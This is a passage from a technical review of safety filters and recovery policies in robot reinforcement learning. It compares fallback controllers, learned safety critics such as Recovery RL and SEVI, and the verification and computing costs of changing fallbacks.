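| Fallbacks | Mean distance from the path at takeover | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 0.406 m | 2.82 s |
| Faster only | 0.392 m | 2.34 s |
| Both | 0.439 m | 2.46 s |

The robot never went more than 1 m from the path. Using both fallbacks instead of the slower one alone let the task controller take the robot about 8 per cent further from the path before a fallback took over, and recovery took less time.

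The filter was less reliable on the real robot, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. When the filter predicted only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed by up to 11 m. With a prediction of 0.5 seconds, more than 40 interventions using either fallback alone produced no violations. With both fallbacks, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, all when the filter switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. There were no violations with a prediction of 0.75 seconds. A second fallback can thus introduce a new way to fail, because each switch relies on the model when the robot is already in danger.

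### Recovery policies without a formal check

Other methods let the fallback learn without requiring proof that it will reach a safe region. This makes them usable on tasks for which nobody can write down the dynamics or the constraints. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replace the rollout with a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the risk of a future violation:

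$$Q(x, u) = c + (1 - c)\, \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(x', u')\right]$$

Here c is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, x′ and u′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later violations. If the estimate for the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, a learned recovery policy acts instead. Both networks keep learning during the task.

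The discount factor limits how early the recovery can begin, even if the critic is perfect. In one navigation task, the discount factor γ was 0.8 and the risk threshold was 0.3. A crash that is certain in five steps has a risk value of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the value is 0.26, and the task policy stays in control. A heavy machine might need more than five steps to avoid a crash.

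Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that used only camera images as input. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the robot. None of the formally checked methods above has handled camera images.

The critic must be trained on examples of violations to recognise them. Before learning began, the researchers deliberately steered the surgical robot towards obstacles, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded transitions contained a violation. This is acceptable if a collision does little damage and someone is supervising, but not if a single crash would destroy the machine.

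Violations also continued during learning. In a simulated task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95 per cent of violations. It had either taken over too late or chosen the wrong actions. On the surgical robot, it was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. A formal filter would have checked both the critic's danger estimate and the recovery policy's actions before allowing the learner's action.

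In the block task, training the recovery policy and the critic beforehand mattered more than updating them during the task. Performance fell sharply without the initial training, but only slightly when both networks stayed fixed afterwards. This is only one task, but the result suggests that continued learning adds little if the initial data already cover the main dangers.

Later work has often kept the recovery policy fixed. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains it in advance on recoveries that a person demonstrated by remote control. Shithil and Liu argue that the policy should not explore on a real robot, because it acts close to failure, where a bad experiment can cause damage. Their critic estimates both the risk and its own uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high.

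Shithil and Liu tested their method on a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector, with three training runs of three hours for each method compared. The arm averaged 15 unsafe events per run, compared with 35 when the same recovery policy relied on a critic that estimated only the risk, and 56 when the same learning method had no recovery policy. The final success rates were 83, 68 and 71 per cent respectively. Because the first two cases used the same recovery policy, the drop from 35 unsafe events to 15 came from deciding better when to use it. Shithil and Liu state that the method cannot guarantee zero violations.

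Engineers can also gradually enlarge the region in which the learner may act without first establishing, as the keep-and-add pattern does, that the machine can return from the added states. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated walking and running robots. A fixed recovery controller takes over when the robot strays too far from its normal posture, and the permitted distance grows on a schedule. The robots fell 21 to 255 times less often than with standard training, but on a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7 per cent of interventions still ended in a fall.

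*RECREG* (2026) trains the task policy and the fallback at the same time and uses estimated probabilities to decide which states are safe. Its shield can allow unsafe actions early on, when the fallback and these estimates are still poor. Rabiee and Safari avoid this problem because their fixed fallbacks work from the start of training.

### What a changing fallback costs

The amount of new verification depends on which part of the fallback changes. A new route to an existing terminal safe set needs only a rollout, which the filter performs anyway, but a new terminal safe set needs its own proof. Computing the whole recoverable set in advance can take hours. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one fallback for a model with only two state variables. At that rate, the 24 candidates they considered would take 40 hours. Once the sets existed, choosing between fallbacks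 took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

Designers can reduce the computation needed for repeated proofs by restricting the fallback's form. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) limits its shields to compact symbolic formulas that a computer can verify efficiently, while the task policy may be a neural network. This restriction may exclude the best fallback. *SafeAdapt* (2026) instead certifies a set of policy parameters, so a policy can change within that set and remain safe without a filter. It applies this method to the task policy, but a fallback that learns could benefit from the same idea.

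Additions also use memory and computing time while the machine runs. The quadrotor stored its 6,229 balls during a 20-second flight, and Uzun and Daş leave limiting their number to future work. In Rabiee and Safari's method, each extra fallback requires computing another rollout at every step and how that rollout depends on the present state. They reduce the number of equations this requires from n + n² to 2n for n state variables, or from 156 to 24 for a quadrotor with 12.

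A region that can only grow is a disadvantage if the model was wrong. Suppose the filter stores a path on the assumption that a car can brake at 8 m/s², and the road later turns out to allow only 6 m/s². The stored path is no longer safe, and neither is any path that ends in it, so the engineers would have to recheck or delete all of them. Rollouts recalculated at every step adapt to a corrected model automatically, although the terminal safe set may still need a new proof.

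Finally, changing the fallback changes the learner's environment. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that in their method the environment can change even within an episode, and that learning in a changing environment is hard to analyse. If the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed after their initial training, the usual theory applies. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise assume in their learning rule that the recovery policy doesn't change as the task policy learns.

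The keep-and-add pattern limits this disruption. If a shielding filter gains a fallback and loses none, it still accepts every action it accepted before, so the learner's records of those actions remain correct. Only records of interventions can become outdated, because the filter may now allow an action it used to replace. An algorithm that marks interventions in its data could discard those records and keep the rest. It would still have to revise its estimates of long-run reward, since an action that once led to the edge of the permitted region may now lead beyond it.
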